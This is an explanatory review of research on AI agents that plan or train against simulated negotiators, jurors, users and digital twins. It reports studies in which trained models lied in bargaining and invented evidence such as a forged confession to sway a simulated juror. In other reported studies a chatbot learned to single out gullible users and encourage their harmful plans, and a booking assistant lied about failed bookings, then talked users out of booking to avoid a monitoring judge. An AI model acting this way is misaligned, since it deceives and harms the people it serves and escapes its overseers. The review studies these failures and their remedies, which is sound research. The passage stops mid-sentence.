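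The paper gives the same limit for the loss from choosing the option that looks best, but that loss can be up to twice the limit. Suppose a buyer would accept offer A 50% of the time and an equally profitable offer B 69% of the time, but the simulation estimates 60% for A and 59% for B. Each estimate is off by 10 points, and the agent chooses A, which is 19 points less likely to be accepted than B.

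### An instruction to be optimistic

The opponent model's prompt calls for an authentic simulation consistent with the opponent's past behaviour. It also instructs the model, when uncertain, to "be optimistic and assume the best outcome" for the agent it is helping.

Optimism of this kind is a standard way to explore in RL. An untried option gets a high estimate, so the agent tries it, and the result replaces the guess. But this optimism can greatly affect a single decision. Suppose the agent is a seller with a cost of $43, choosing between three asking prices, and there is no deal if the buyer refuses. In some simulations, the transcripts don't indicate how the buyer would respond, so the opponent model follows the instruction and accepts. In the rest, it predicts the buyer's response accurately.

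| Asking price | Profit if accepted | Real chance of acceptance | Real average profit | Share of unclear simulations | Simulated chance | Simulated average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 7 | 90% | 6.3 | 0% | 90% | 6.3 |
| $55 | 12 | 60% | 7.2 | 10% | 64% | 7.7 |
| $61 | 18 | 20% | 3.6 | 50% | 60% | 10.8 |

The best price is $55, but the agent asks for $61. It expects a profit of 10.8 but earns 3.6 on average, half of what it would have earned at $55. The instruction inflates the estimates most for the offers with the least evidence, which adds to the optimizer's curse. If the model had assumed refusal in the unclear cases, $55 would still have had the highest estimated profit, at 6.5 compared with 6.3 for $50.

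In a repeated game, the mistake costs little. Each attempt at $61 costs 3.6 compared with asking for $55, and after a few refusals the transcripts show that this buyer will not pay $61. If the buyer accepted $61 every time, the extra profit from one round would cover the cost of three attempts. But someone selling a house usually negotiates with each buyer only once, and an offended buyer may not come back.

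The paper compares several ways of drafting and ranking the messages, but it reports no test without the optimistic instruction. It is therefore unknown whether the instruction helped, or how much.

### How model bargainers differ from people

An opponent model that reacts differently from a person can mislead an agent even without such an instruction. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) describes language models making deals after moves that would probably have stalled talks with a human. In one dialogue, a buyer played by GPT-4o-mini offers $350 for a bicycle. The seller, played by Gemini 1.5 Pro, comes down to $375. The buyer then lowers its offer to $340, and they still reach a deal.

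The same group reports a similar case in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), in which a buyer's offer drops from $480 to $475 and then $450 before returning to $480. People's offers usually move steadily towards agreement. A planner that simulated sellers like these would conclude that lowering an offer carries no penalty.

That a person would have stalled is the researchers' judgement, because nobody bargained with the models. People only compared finished dialogues, 20 of them in the first study and 180 in the second. The 2025 study also found that most models reached deals more often with models from the same series. This could be a problem for an agent that uses its own underlying model to simulate the other side, as the February system usually did. (When agent and opponent were both Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers used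 a smaller Gemini model to simulate the opponent, to avoid this kind of bias.)

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared language models directly with people, using records of house-sale negotiations from an earlier study. The asking price was $240,000, the buyer could pay up to $235,000, and the seller would accept no less than $225,000. The team had four small OpenAI models play both sides of the same sale, 100 times each. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers and took its midpoint as that side's anchor. They also calculated a rigidity index, which is close to 1 if a negotiator makes all their concessions in a short burst and close to 0 if they concede steadily throughout.

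| Negotiators | Median price | Buyer's anchor | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,500 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $225,000 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $225,000 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

People settled in the middle of the possible range, while two of the four models settled at the seller's minimum. The model sellers timed their concessions much as people did, but the model buyers conceded far more evenly than people. An agent that used one of those two models to simulate a seller would predict that it could buy the house for about $225,000, and might lose the house by insisting on that price with a human seller. An agent selling to a person might wrongly treat a long stretch without concessions as a final refusal,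 because its simulated buyers never went that long without conceding.

Part of the gap may come from the instructions. Shah and colleagues also tested scenarios where one side had a stronger position, and the prompts they printed for these give the buyer a target price of $225,000. If the main comparison used the same wording, a buyer that anchors at exactly $225,000 is just following the prompt.

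The scenarios with unequal power are harder to explain this way. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000, the most the buyer could pay, whether the buyer had plenty of alternatives or was desperate to move. GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios when the prompt included details of the house. The study had no human results for these scenarios, but people would probably settle at different prices depending on who needed the deal more. All four models are small and now old, so the figures may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

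### Knowing what the other side wants

A larger model can work out a counterpart's preferences quite well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-235B play both the buyer and the seller of a car, negotiating ten terms that included price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each side had private weights for how much each term mattered, and in some trials one or both sides also received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers read the models' written reasoning to see what each side believed about the other. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the beliefs held by buyers who had the seller's list correctly matched one of the seller's top five priorities and the direction the seller preferred.

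This knowledge did not reliably help the side that had it. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the ideal deal, informing only the seller lowered the seller's average result from 0.446 to 0.402 and raised the buyer's from 0.650 to 0.719. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. Sellers tended to use what they knew to accommodate the buyer. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got their way in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who conceded on the model or the interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. Final prices followed the first price mentioned much more closely than they followed how much either side cared about price.

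Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% without making the deals more efficient. They suggest that agents need to search explicitly over sequences of offers, which is roughly what the February system does. That seems a sensible remedy for poor planning, but the search still needs an accurate simulation of the opponent. If the simulated seller is as accommodating as the sellers in this experiment, the search will rate asking for everything as a successful strategy.

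The results also show that an opponent model needs separate tests of how well it predicts the opponent's priorities and how well it predicts their reactions to offers. A model may correctly predict that a seller cares most about price and still be wrong about how the seller will react to a low offer, and checking only the predicted priorities would not reveal that error.

### A buyer trained against a model seller

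RL can teach an agent to bargain without any search at the moment of decision. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy 802 products taken from Amazon listings. The seller was another copy of the same model, which did not learn. After each deal, the buyer received the reward:

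R = (B − P) / |B − C|,

where B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the agreed price. If the budget exceeds the cost, a buyer who pays only the seller's cost scores 1 and one who spends the whole budget scores 0. Walking away also scores 0, and offering more than the budget ends the negotiation with a score of −1.

The researchers expected the buyer to look for errors in the simulated seller. If the seller agreed to a price below its own cost, the software blocked the reply so that the buyer could not profit from it. This prevents the most obvious form of predictor exploitation, but it does not address a seller that stays above cost and gives in more easily than a person would, because the software has no rule for how stubborn a seller should be.

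The buyer first learned to open with much lower offers, and by about the twelfth round of training they were so low that the seller often walked away. The buyer then raised its offers and the deal rate recovered. From the thirtieth round it lowered them again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal. Liu and colleagues attribute this last phase to the buyer becoming more persuasive. The buyer may also have learned how much this particular seller would tolerate, since it met no other during training.

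In one negotiation, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 for a $70 cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, falsely said it could go no higher, and got the cologne for $30. Some human sellers would have stopped replying after the $10 offer.

In tests on 128 other products, the trained buyer made a deal 92% of the time and captured 84% of the range between the seller's cost and its own budget in those deals. GPT-5.4, then a leading OpenAI model, also made a deal 92% of the time but captured only 44%. Against a seller played by GPT-5.4, which the trained buyer had not trained with, its share fell to 41% and its deal rate to 75%. GPT-5.4 as a buyer captured 18% from this seller but made a deal 91% of the time. The training therefore raised the buyer's share even against an unfamiliar model, but the drop in its deal rate suggests that how hard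 it had learned to push was partly specific to the seller it trained with.

(The paper also gives 0.408 as the buyer's average reward against GPT-5.4. This can't be right if the quarter of negotiations without a deal scored 0. The average should be about 0.31, which is still well above the 0.17 that the same calculation gives for GPT-5.4 as a buyer.)

The researchers also tested the buyer with sellers that begged, insulted it or refused to compromise. The buyer had not encountered these sellers in training, but each was the training seller with an extra paragraph of instructions.

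| Seller's role in the test | Share captured by the trained buyer | Share captured by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No special role | 84% | 44% |
| Begging | 70% | 42% |
| Insulting | 50% | 14% |
| Unyielding | 13% | 2% |

The trained buyer did better than GPT-5.4 with every seller, so changing the seller's tone did not undo what the buyer had learned. But these results are weak evidence about people in such moods. The begging seller had to sound desperate at every turn, but it had the same costs as before and no need for the money. A person who needs the money might accept almost any offer, and one who feels insulted might refuse a good offer out of anger.

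### What happened with real people

None of the agents in these 2025 and 2026 studies bargained with a person, but an older experiment suggests what could go wrong. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained a small language model on conversations in which pairs of people divided up books, hats and balls. They trained one version further by reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the model, and had a second version simulate the rest of the conversation before choosing each message. A third version did both. The researchers tested all of them with people.

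When these agents reached a deal with a person, they got better terms than the agent that only imitated people. But they also failed to reach a deal significantly more often, which the researchers blamed largely on the agents' aggressive tactics. A simulated partner who rarely walks away makes hard bargaining look better than it is. Chen's simulated matchmaking customers also put up too little resistance, even though modern language models are far more capable than those of 2017.

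The best-known success in negotiating with people came in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. Players negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once, and nothing binds them to their promises. Liu and colleagues describe Meta's CICERO (2022) as the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in the game. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. No message in those games indicated that the other players suspected a machine, so the result may not carry over to people who know they are playing against an AI.

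### Staying close to human play

Like the February system, CICERO predicted the other players at decision time. Its designers did not want it to expect perfect play from everyone, an expectation that had made self-play agents poor partners in Overcooked. They also did not want it to rely purely on imitation, because a model trained on records of human games picks up misleading correlations between messages and moves. For example, a message confirming that a player will leave a city usually follows a real agreement, so the model may predict that the player will leave whenever someone sends such a message, even without an agreement. This is the same kind of error as in the 1,000 gaps in traffic.

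CICERO combined imitation with search, using a method called KL-regularized search. It chooses the policy π that maximizes:

E[Q(a)] − λ · KL(π ‖ τ), with a drawn from π.

Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, and τ is a human policy learned by behaviour cloning, which gives the probability that a person would take each action. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from τ:

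KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / τ(a)], summed over all actions.

It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows when π often chooses actions that people rarely choose. The best policy has a simple form:

π(a) is proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ).

The search starts from the human probability of each action and raises it if the action's estimated value is high. The number λ controls how closely π follows human play. If λ is very large, π is almost pure imitation, and if it is close to zero, π nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value. CICERO modelled the other players this way as well as itself, so it expected them to pursue their own interests in roughly the way people do.

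In the earlier example, the optimistic simulation valued the three asking prices at 6.3, 7.7 and 10.8. Suppose that human sellers in the same position ask for $50 45% of the time, $55 50% of the time and $61 5% of the time. The agent would then choose as follows:

| λ | Asks for $50 | Asks for $55 | Asks for $61 | Real average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 52% | 7% | 6.6 |
| 2 | 23% | 52% | 25% | 6.1 |
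| 0.5 | under 1% | 2% | 98% | 3.7 |

A large λ protects the agent from its inflated estimate for $61, because human sellers rarely ask for that much. But if the estimates had been accurate, a λ of 0.5 would have earned about 7.1, more than any row in the table. The designer therefore has to decide whether to rely on the predictions or on what human players usually do. The right λ depends on how wrong the predictions are, which is hard to know before the agent has negotiated with real people.

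The method also assumes that the human policy is right. Suppose the records came from a booming market in which sellers asked for $61 in 60% of cases, $55 in 30% and $50 in 10%. With λ at 10, the agent would ask for $61 about half the time even if it predicted the present buyer perfectly. Raising λ would make this worse. The cloned policy may also give a probability of zero to any action that doesn't appear in the records. The penalty for that action is then infinite, so the search will never choose it or predict that anyone else will, however sensible it is.

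CICERO could draw on a large archive of games between people. Developers of a bargaining agent may have no such archive for their market and be tempted to use a general language model as the human policy. If that model bargains like the ones Shah and colleagues tested, the penalty will keep the agent's behaviour close to that of buyers who concede steadily and sellers who settle for their minimum. Liu and colleagues used no such penalty, so only the reward limited how far their buyer could depart from how people bargain.

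## Persuading a simulated juror

A buyer who pushes too hard loses the deal, which shows in the results, but an agent trying to change someone's mind has no price or contract by which to judge its success. Its developers have to ask the person what they now believe or, in training, ask a simulated person. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied what a language model learns when its reward is based on these answers, in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used background planning, in which the model played the prosecutor in historical trials and was rewarded for shifting a simulated juror's stated belief.

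### A reward for shifting belief

The cases come from the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court, and date from 1674 to 1913. Each has a short background and a fixed list of evidence, such as a constable's account of where he found stolen clothes. The prosecutor sees the whole list, the juror sees only what the prosecutor presents, and there is no defence lawyer. Wei and colleagues used 1,121 cases for training and kept 100 for testing.

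The prosecutors were two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A larger Qwen model played the juror. The prosecutor made three speeches in each case, and after each one the juror replied and stated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The juror was either neutral, starting at 50%, or stubborn, starting at 10% with instructions to require overwhelming evidence.

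The prosecutor's reward was:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · r_f,

where μ₀ is the juror's initial belief in the defendant's guilt, μ₃ is the belief after the third speech, and r_f is a score for following the required format. The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest, but nothing in the reward depended on honesty.

Training made the prosecutors very persuasive. With the stubborn juror, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. This juror started out 10% sure of guilt, so a shift of 0.86 left it 96% sure on average.

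The researchers also had a language model audit each conversation for 42 persuasion strategies. They classed 11 of these as misaligned because those strategies distort the facts or coerce the listener. Misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%, and fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end of training, the smaller model invented evidence in nearly every game with the stubborn juror and in 73% of games with the neutral one. Both models also fabricated more in two settings outside their training, promoting a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

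One test case concerns two men on trial for stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first speech, the simulated juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and remarked that nobody had seen the theft or confessed to it. The trained model's second speech included two items that were not in the evidence. One was a confession, a note in one defendant's handwriting that read "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." The other was footage from a pub's surveillance camera, although the court records end in 1913.

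### Why invented evidence paid

During training, the model attempts the same case several times, and the attempts that score above average are reinforced. If most attempts rely on the real evidence and one adds an invented written confession that the juror believes, that attempt scores highest, and similar inventions become more likely. Once a prosecutor has presented all the real evidence on the list, it can repeat or reinterpret that evidence, but it can add more only by inventing it, and there is no limit to how many witnesses it can invent.

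The juror had little reason to doubt any of this. Its instructions said that the prosecutor might hold things back, but that "the evidence they do reveal is always true". The effect of that assurance can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of guilty defendants leave a written confession, compared with 0.1% of innocent ones. A juror who starts with a 10% probability of guilt and accepts the note as genuine multiplies the odds of guilt by 100, from 1:9 to 100:9, which is a probability of 92%.

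Now suppose the juror knows that prosecutors without a real confession invent one 20% of the time. A note will appear in 28% of cases against guilty defendants and about 20% of cases against innocent ones. The odds of guilt rise by a factor of only 1.4, and the juror's belief goes from 10% to 13%. The instruction to trust the evidence was reasonable for an honest prosecutor, but it stayed in place while training made the prosecutor dishonest. This is plan-induced shift, and it led to the reward for fabrication.

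Wei and colleagues also measured which strategies went with larger shifts in belief across 8,800 conversations, controlling for the strength of each case, the model and the prompt. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and dictating the juror's belief were among the strategies most strongly associated with success. Logical argument and anchoring, in which the speaker sets an early reference point, also did well. Honest methods could therefore earn a high reward too, but they had no advantage over dishonest ones. These are correlations, so they do not prove that the strategies caused the shifts.

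The same pattern appears outside courtrooms. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

### Deception or hallucination

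Wei and colleagues call it deception when a model invents a confession that it can tell is not in the evidence, and hallucination when it cannot tell. To separate the two, they took 100 fabricated claims from each model at each of three stages: before training, halfway through and at the end. They then asked the model at each stage whether the claims were true. In one version of the test, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, it saw the conversation up to the fabrication, and the judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer.

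Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognize, so they had become more blatant. But the models also got worse at recognizing a fixed set of fabrications as training went on, and they made more mistakes when playing the prosecutor than when not. Wei and colleagues conclude that both deception and hallucination occur.

The model's answer afterwards is only indirect evidence of what went on while it was writing the speech. The paper's sample question is whether it is true that no one reported seeing a phantom on the night of a killing in Hammersmith. That question is also doubtful, because under the auditor's instructions, statements about what is missing from the record do not count as fabrications.

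If the models invented evidence mainly because they could not recognize fabrications, teaching them to recognize fabrications should help. In a further experiment, the researchers trained them on real evidence, paraphrased evidence, evidence with one altered detail and fabricated claims. The models became almost perfect at identifying fabrications, yet used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Evidently, learning to recognize false claims when asked about them did not teach the models to leave such claims out of their speeches.

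### Which remedies worked

Adding a list of permitted and forbidden strategies to the prompt reduced misaligned strategies by 6.2% in the smaller model and 13.8% in the larger one before any RL. Training the models first on clean examples, in which the prosecutor used no misaligned strategy, reduced them further. Examples written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini gave a 45.1% reduction in the smaller model. Most of these reductions disappeared once RL rewarded only belief shift.

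One model's written reasoning shows how little effect the rules had. In an assault case, it listed the forbidden strategies and wrote that it would make no false claims. It then presented a letter that was not in the evidence. The letter was dated 1 November 1849, supposedly a week before the assault, which took place on 3 November.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that the auditor found:

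r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · r_f − 0.3 · Σ xₖ,

where xₖ is 1 if strategy k appears anywhere in the game and 0 otherwise. Together with the list of rules, this reduced misaligned strategies by 56.7% in the smaller model and 55.3% in the larger one. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples as well brought the reductions to 72.1% and 60.5%, the best balance of persuasion and honesty in the study.

The penalty also made the prosecutors less persuasive. With the rules and the penalty but no clean examples, the smaller model's belief shift grew by 27.3% in training. It grew by about 76% when the reward counted belief alone, though that training started from a different prompt. In the case of the sailor's clothes, a model trained with the rules, the examples and the penalty used mostly the real evidence, and the stubborn juror still reached 82% after two speeches.

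The formula may explain why coercion declined more than distortion. Because xₖ records only whether a strategy appears, a prosecutor loses 0.3 for one invented witness and nothing more for another five. With the stubborn juror, whose belief can rise by at most 0.9, the prosecutor still gains from fabricating whenever its inventions raise that belief by more than 0.3 in total. A penalty for each false claim would also penalise the additional inventions, but Wei and colleagues did not test one.

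### One model as juror and auditor

The same Qwen model played the juror, audited the strategies and set the penalties. If the model fails to detect some kind of pressure, that pressure may sway the juror and also get past the auditor, so the prosecutor earns a reward without a penalty. The risk is smaller for invented evidence, because the auditor could compare each claim with the full list, which the juror never saw.

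Doctoral students reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 conversations and agreed with 95% of them. This is reassuring, but the students were checking verdicts the auditor had already given, which tends to raise agreement. None of the 30 conversations came from a prosecutor trained only on belief shift, the kind that fabricated the most.

Wei and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another Chinese developer, as the juror. The remedies ranked in much the same order, so the results do not depend on one juror model. However, no humans served as jurors, and the researchers acknowledge that simulated jurors may not respond as people do.

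### What changes people's minds and what changes a model's

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared language models with people, using a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters use a symbol to mark replies that change their minds. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. They then asked eight language models to play the poster and judge each reply separately.

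They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The eight models scored between 0.079 and 0.178. Half of the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement was 50%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, was therefore right about 59% of the time. The worst was right about 54% of the time.

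The researchers also estimated how features of a reply related to whether it persuaded. In the table below, an odds ratio above 1 means replies with more of a feature were more likely to persuade, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Content that departs from the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
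| Definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Inclusive words such as "we" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

Long replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. New ideas also helped persuade people, whereas simulated posters were more often persuaded by replies close to what the poster had already written. Models gave too much weight to claims of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience, and too little to emotion. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 41.7% of people and 24.3% of simulated posters, although there were only about 60 such replies.

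Playing a role made the models easier to persuade. When Chen and colleagues asked them to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight accepted fewer arguments. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted a failed argument in 8.6% of all judgements, down from 37.6%, but wrongly rejected a successful one in 38.2%, up from 8.0%. A simulated juror also plays a role, so it may be too easy to persuade.

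The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, which makes the test with a second juror model less reassuring. However, a short forum reply is very different from three speeches to a juror, and a poster may change their mind without marking it. The comparison is a good reason to distrust simulated belief change in general, but it doesn't show which of the prosecutor's tactics would fail with people.

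### Tactics that work only on the simulator

Telling the juror what to believe may well work better on a simulated juror than on a person. In a forgery case, the larger trained prosecutor announced that the probability of guilt was now "98% or higher". The simulated juror has to answer with a single number, so hearing a number in the prosecutor's speech may raise its answer. A person might just find the announcement presumptuous.

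There is some evidence that assertion of this kind sways models. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) included a persuader that gave no arguments and instead repeated one sentence at every turn, stating that the proposition under discussion was true or that it was false. On average, this shifted the beliefs of two kinds of simulated target more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments shifted the target's belief by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the repeated sentence shifted it by 0.89.

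The researchers then ranked the repeated sentence against five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. It came second with an ordinary simulated target and first with one whose prompt also described how its beliefs were connected. An agent trained with either target could learn to repeat itself. A customer who raised an objection and heard the same claim again would probably lose patience, and the company would have paid for training that made its agent worse. Nobody tested the repeated sentence on people, so their resistance to it is only a reasonable assumption.

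Moore and colleagues also built a target with an explicit network of related beliefs and a fixed rule for updating them. The repeated sentence was the least persuasive approach with this target. A language model rated the target's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for those of real participants and 65 for the ordinary target's. But its average error in matching the final beliefs of particular people was 0.143, hardly better than the ordinary target's 0.145. The new target is useful because it resists empty repetition, but it does not yet model individual people accurately.

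Real participants also varied more than two juror profiles can represent. In conversations with GPT-5, 44 people barely changed their view, moving 0.04 on average, while another 40 moved 0.44. The second group tended to shift early and then drift partway back.

The same persuader can therefore look strong or weak depending on its target. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader against simulated people with hidden reasons to resist, such as a threat to their identity or a dislike of pressure. It learned to ask about the target's concerns in its first turn, and did so about 80% of the time. Its success rate was 45%, 52% or 75%, depending on which of three language models played the target. The researchers leave open whether it would persuade real people.

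### Tactics that also work on people

Invented evidence may well be different, because a false confession is new and specific information to someone who cannot check it, and people on the Reddit forum responded to new content more than models did. No study here has tested the prosecutor's fabrications on people, but trials of AI persuasion give reason for concern.

Language models can persuade people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant difference between models and human persuaders, with an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Results varied widely between studies, and the literature search ended in May 2025, so the newest model included was Claude 3.7. OpenAI's o3 did better than human persuaders in a later experiment in *Large Language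 Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), in which people were free to act on their own preferences. The difference was significant in one of two conditions.

The most direct evidence comes from a chatbot that chose its replies by querying a model of people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. The researchers trained a predictor on 56,283 conversations to estimate how much each reply would change a real person's political opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. It queried the predictor at decision time, as the negotiation system did when searching over drafts, but this predictor was trained on human reactions.

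Choosing replies this way increased the persuasive effect of two open models on people by 2.3 percentage points on average, and the smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. It also made the models state more facts, or apparent facts. Across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

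A more accurate model of people is therefore only a partial remedy. It would stop an agent from learning tactics that do not persuade people, such as empty repetition. But if people believe false claims that they cannot check, an accurate model will give those claims a high score, and an agent rewarded for changing beliefs will learn to make them. Correcting the model's errors does not prevent this, because the agent is exploiting a weakness in people.

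Simulators can also miss tactics that work on people. The February study with o3, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, compared people with a "rational bot" that responded only to relevant information. It reports that both o3 and human persuaders succeeded far more often with people than they would have with the bot. The Old Bailey juror was also told to be rational, so a tactic that failed to persuade it might still work on a real jury.

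Counting manipulative tactics does not show how much harm they do. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion did not track how much people's beliefs changed. Language models predicted this change moderately well, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but some consistently overestimated it and others consistently underestimated it.

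*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers nine experiments with 10,101 people and measures separately how often a model uses manipulative cues and whether people change their beliefs or behaviour. Both measures matter for the prosecutor, because showing a juror a forged confession is manipulative even if the juror recognises the forgery.

### Users who can be manipulated

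A tactic can also work on a small group of people and fail with everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how training can single out such a group. They trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. Most gave good ratings for sound advice, but a minority gave them for encouragement to go ahead. This minority's background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

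Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The reward favoured this behaviour because both groups rated it well. The chatbot could recognize these users from other differences between the groups, without being told who was gullible.

Harm aimed at so few people is easy to miss. The human check of the Old Bailey auditor used 30 conversations, and a random sample of that size would have a 55% chance of including none of the 2%. A sample would need about 150 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The chatbot trained with 2% of such users also scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

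The remedies had mixed results. Ordinary safety examples had little effect on the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also tried removing conversations that another model judged harmful. A travel-booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings then stopped lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the judge model was less likely to flag.

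The study used two kinds of simulated user, both written by the researchers, so it cannot show how many real people would reward harmful advice. But the training needs only ratings, which companies can collect from real users. Using those ratings would remove the simulator's errors but would still reward a chatbot for telling a vulnerable user what they want to hear.

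## Digital twins: predicted people who are too much alike

The Old Bailey prosecutor practised on two kinds of juror, and the therapy chatbot on two kinds of user. Real populations are far more varied, so an obvious improvement is to give the model a detailed profile of one real person at a time. The model then acts as that person's digital twin. A planner could query a customer's twin before choosing an offer, or an agent could train in advance with thousands of twins. The studies below tested only the twins' predictions, not planners that use them, so the conclusions about planners are partly inference.

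### Twins of 1,784 people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of digital twins so far. The researchers used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 US adults' answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each person's full answers and had it respond to new surveys as that person. 1,784 of the real people answered the same questions in 19 new studies, which covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

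For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones across participants. The average was 0.197, where 1 would mean that the twins captured the differences between people perfectly and 0 that they captured none. If the answers followed a bell curve, twins with that correlation would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Profiles with only 14 demographic facts gave a correlation of 0.145.

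The first of the five distortions the researchers identified is that the twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed from the real person's by an average of 0.252, but from GPT-4.1's answer with an empty profile by only 0.175. The twins also relied on demographic stereotypes. Their answers differed by an average of only 0.132 from those of twins built from the demographic facts alone, although some similarity is expected because the full profile includes those facts. Accuracy also differed between social groups.

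The last two distortions concern the content of the answers. One is that the twins were more trusting of other people than the participants were, and friendlier to technology, for example in accepting hiring algorithms. The other is that they were too rational and too well informed. The twins showed the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training data described the famous one. A planner that used these twins in an unfamiliar setting might therefore underestimate how many customers stick with a default.

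Changing the underlying model did not help much. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall, and the highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero. (The study predates the strongest models of late 2026.) Part of the problem is the profiles. Peng and colleagues gave the same profiles to a conventional machine-learning program, along with up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation still stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen no answers to the question, matched the program when it was trained on about 180 people's answers. A company that only wants a rough ranking of its customers could therefore use twins instead of running a survey.

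### How the same twins can score 88%

Two earlier studies reported much better results. Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews, and Toubia and colleagues created Twin-2K-500 and tested its first twins. Both studies used relative accuracy, which is a twin's accuracy divided by how accurately people repeat their own answers when asked again later. The interview twins reached 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, and the Twin-2K-500 twins reached 88%.

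For questions answered on a scale, the accuracy measure used with Twin-2K-500 is:

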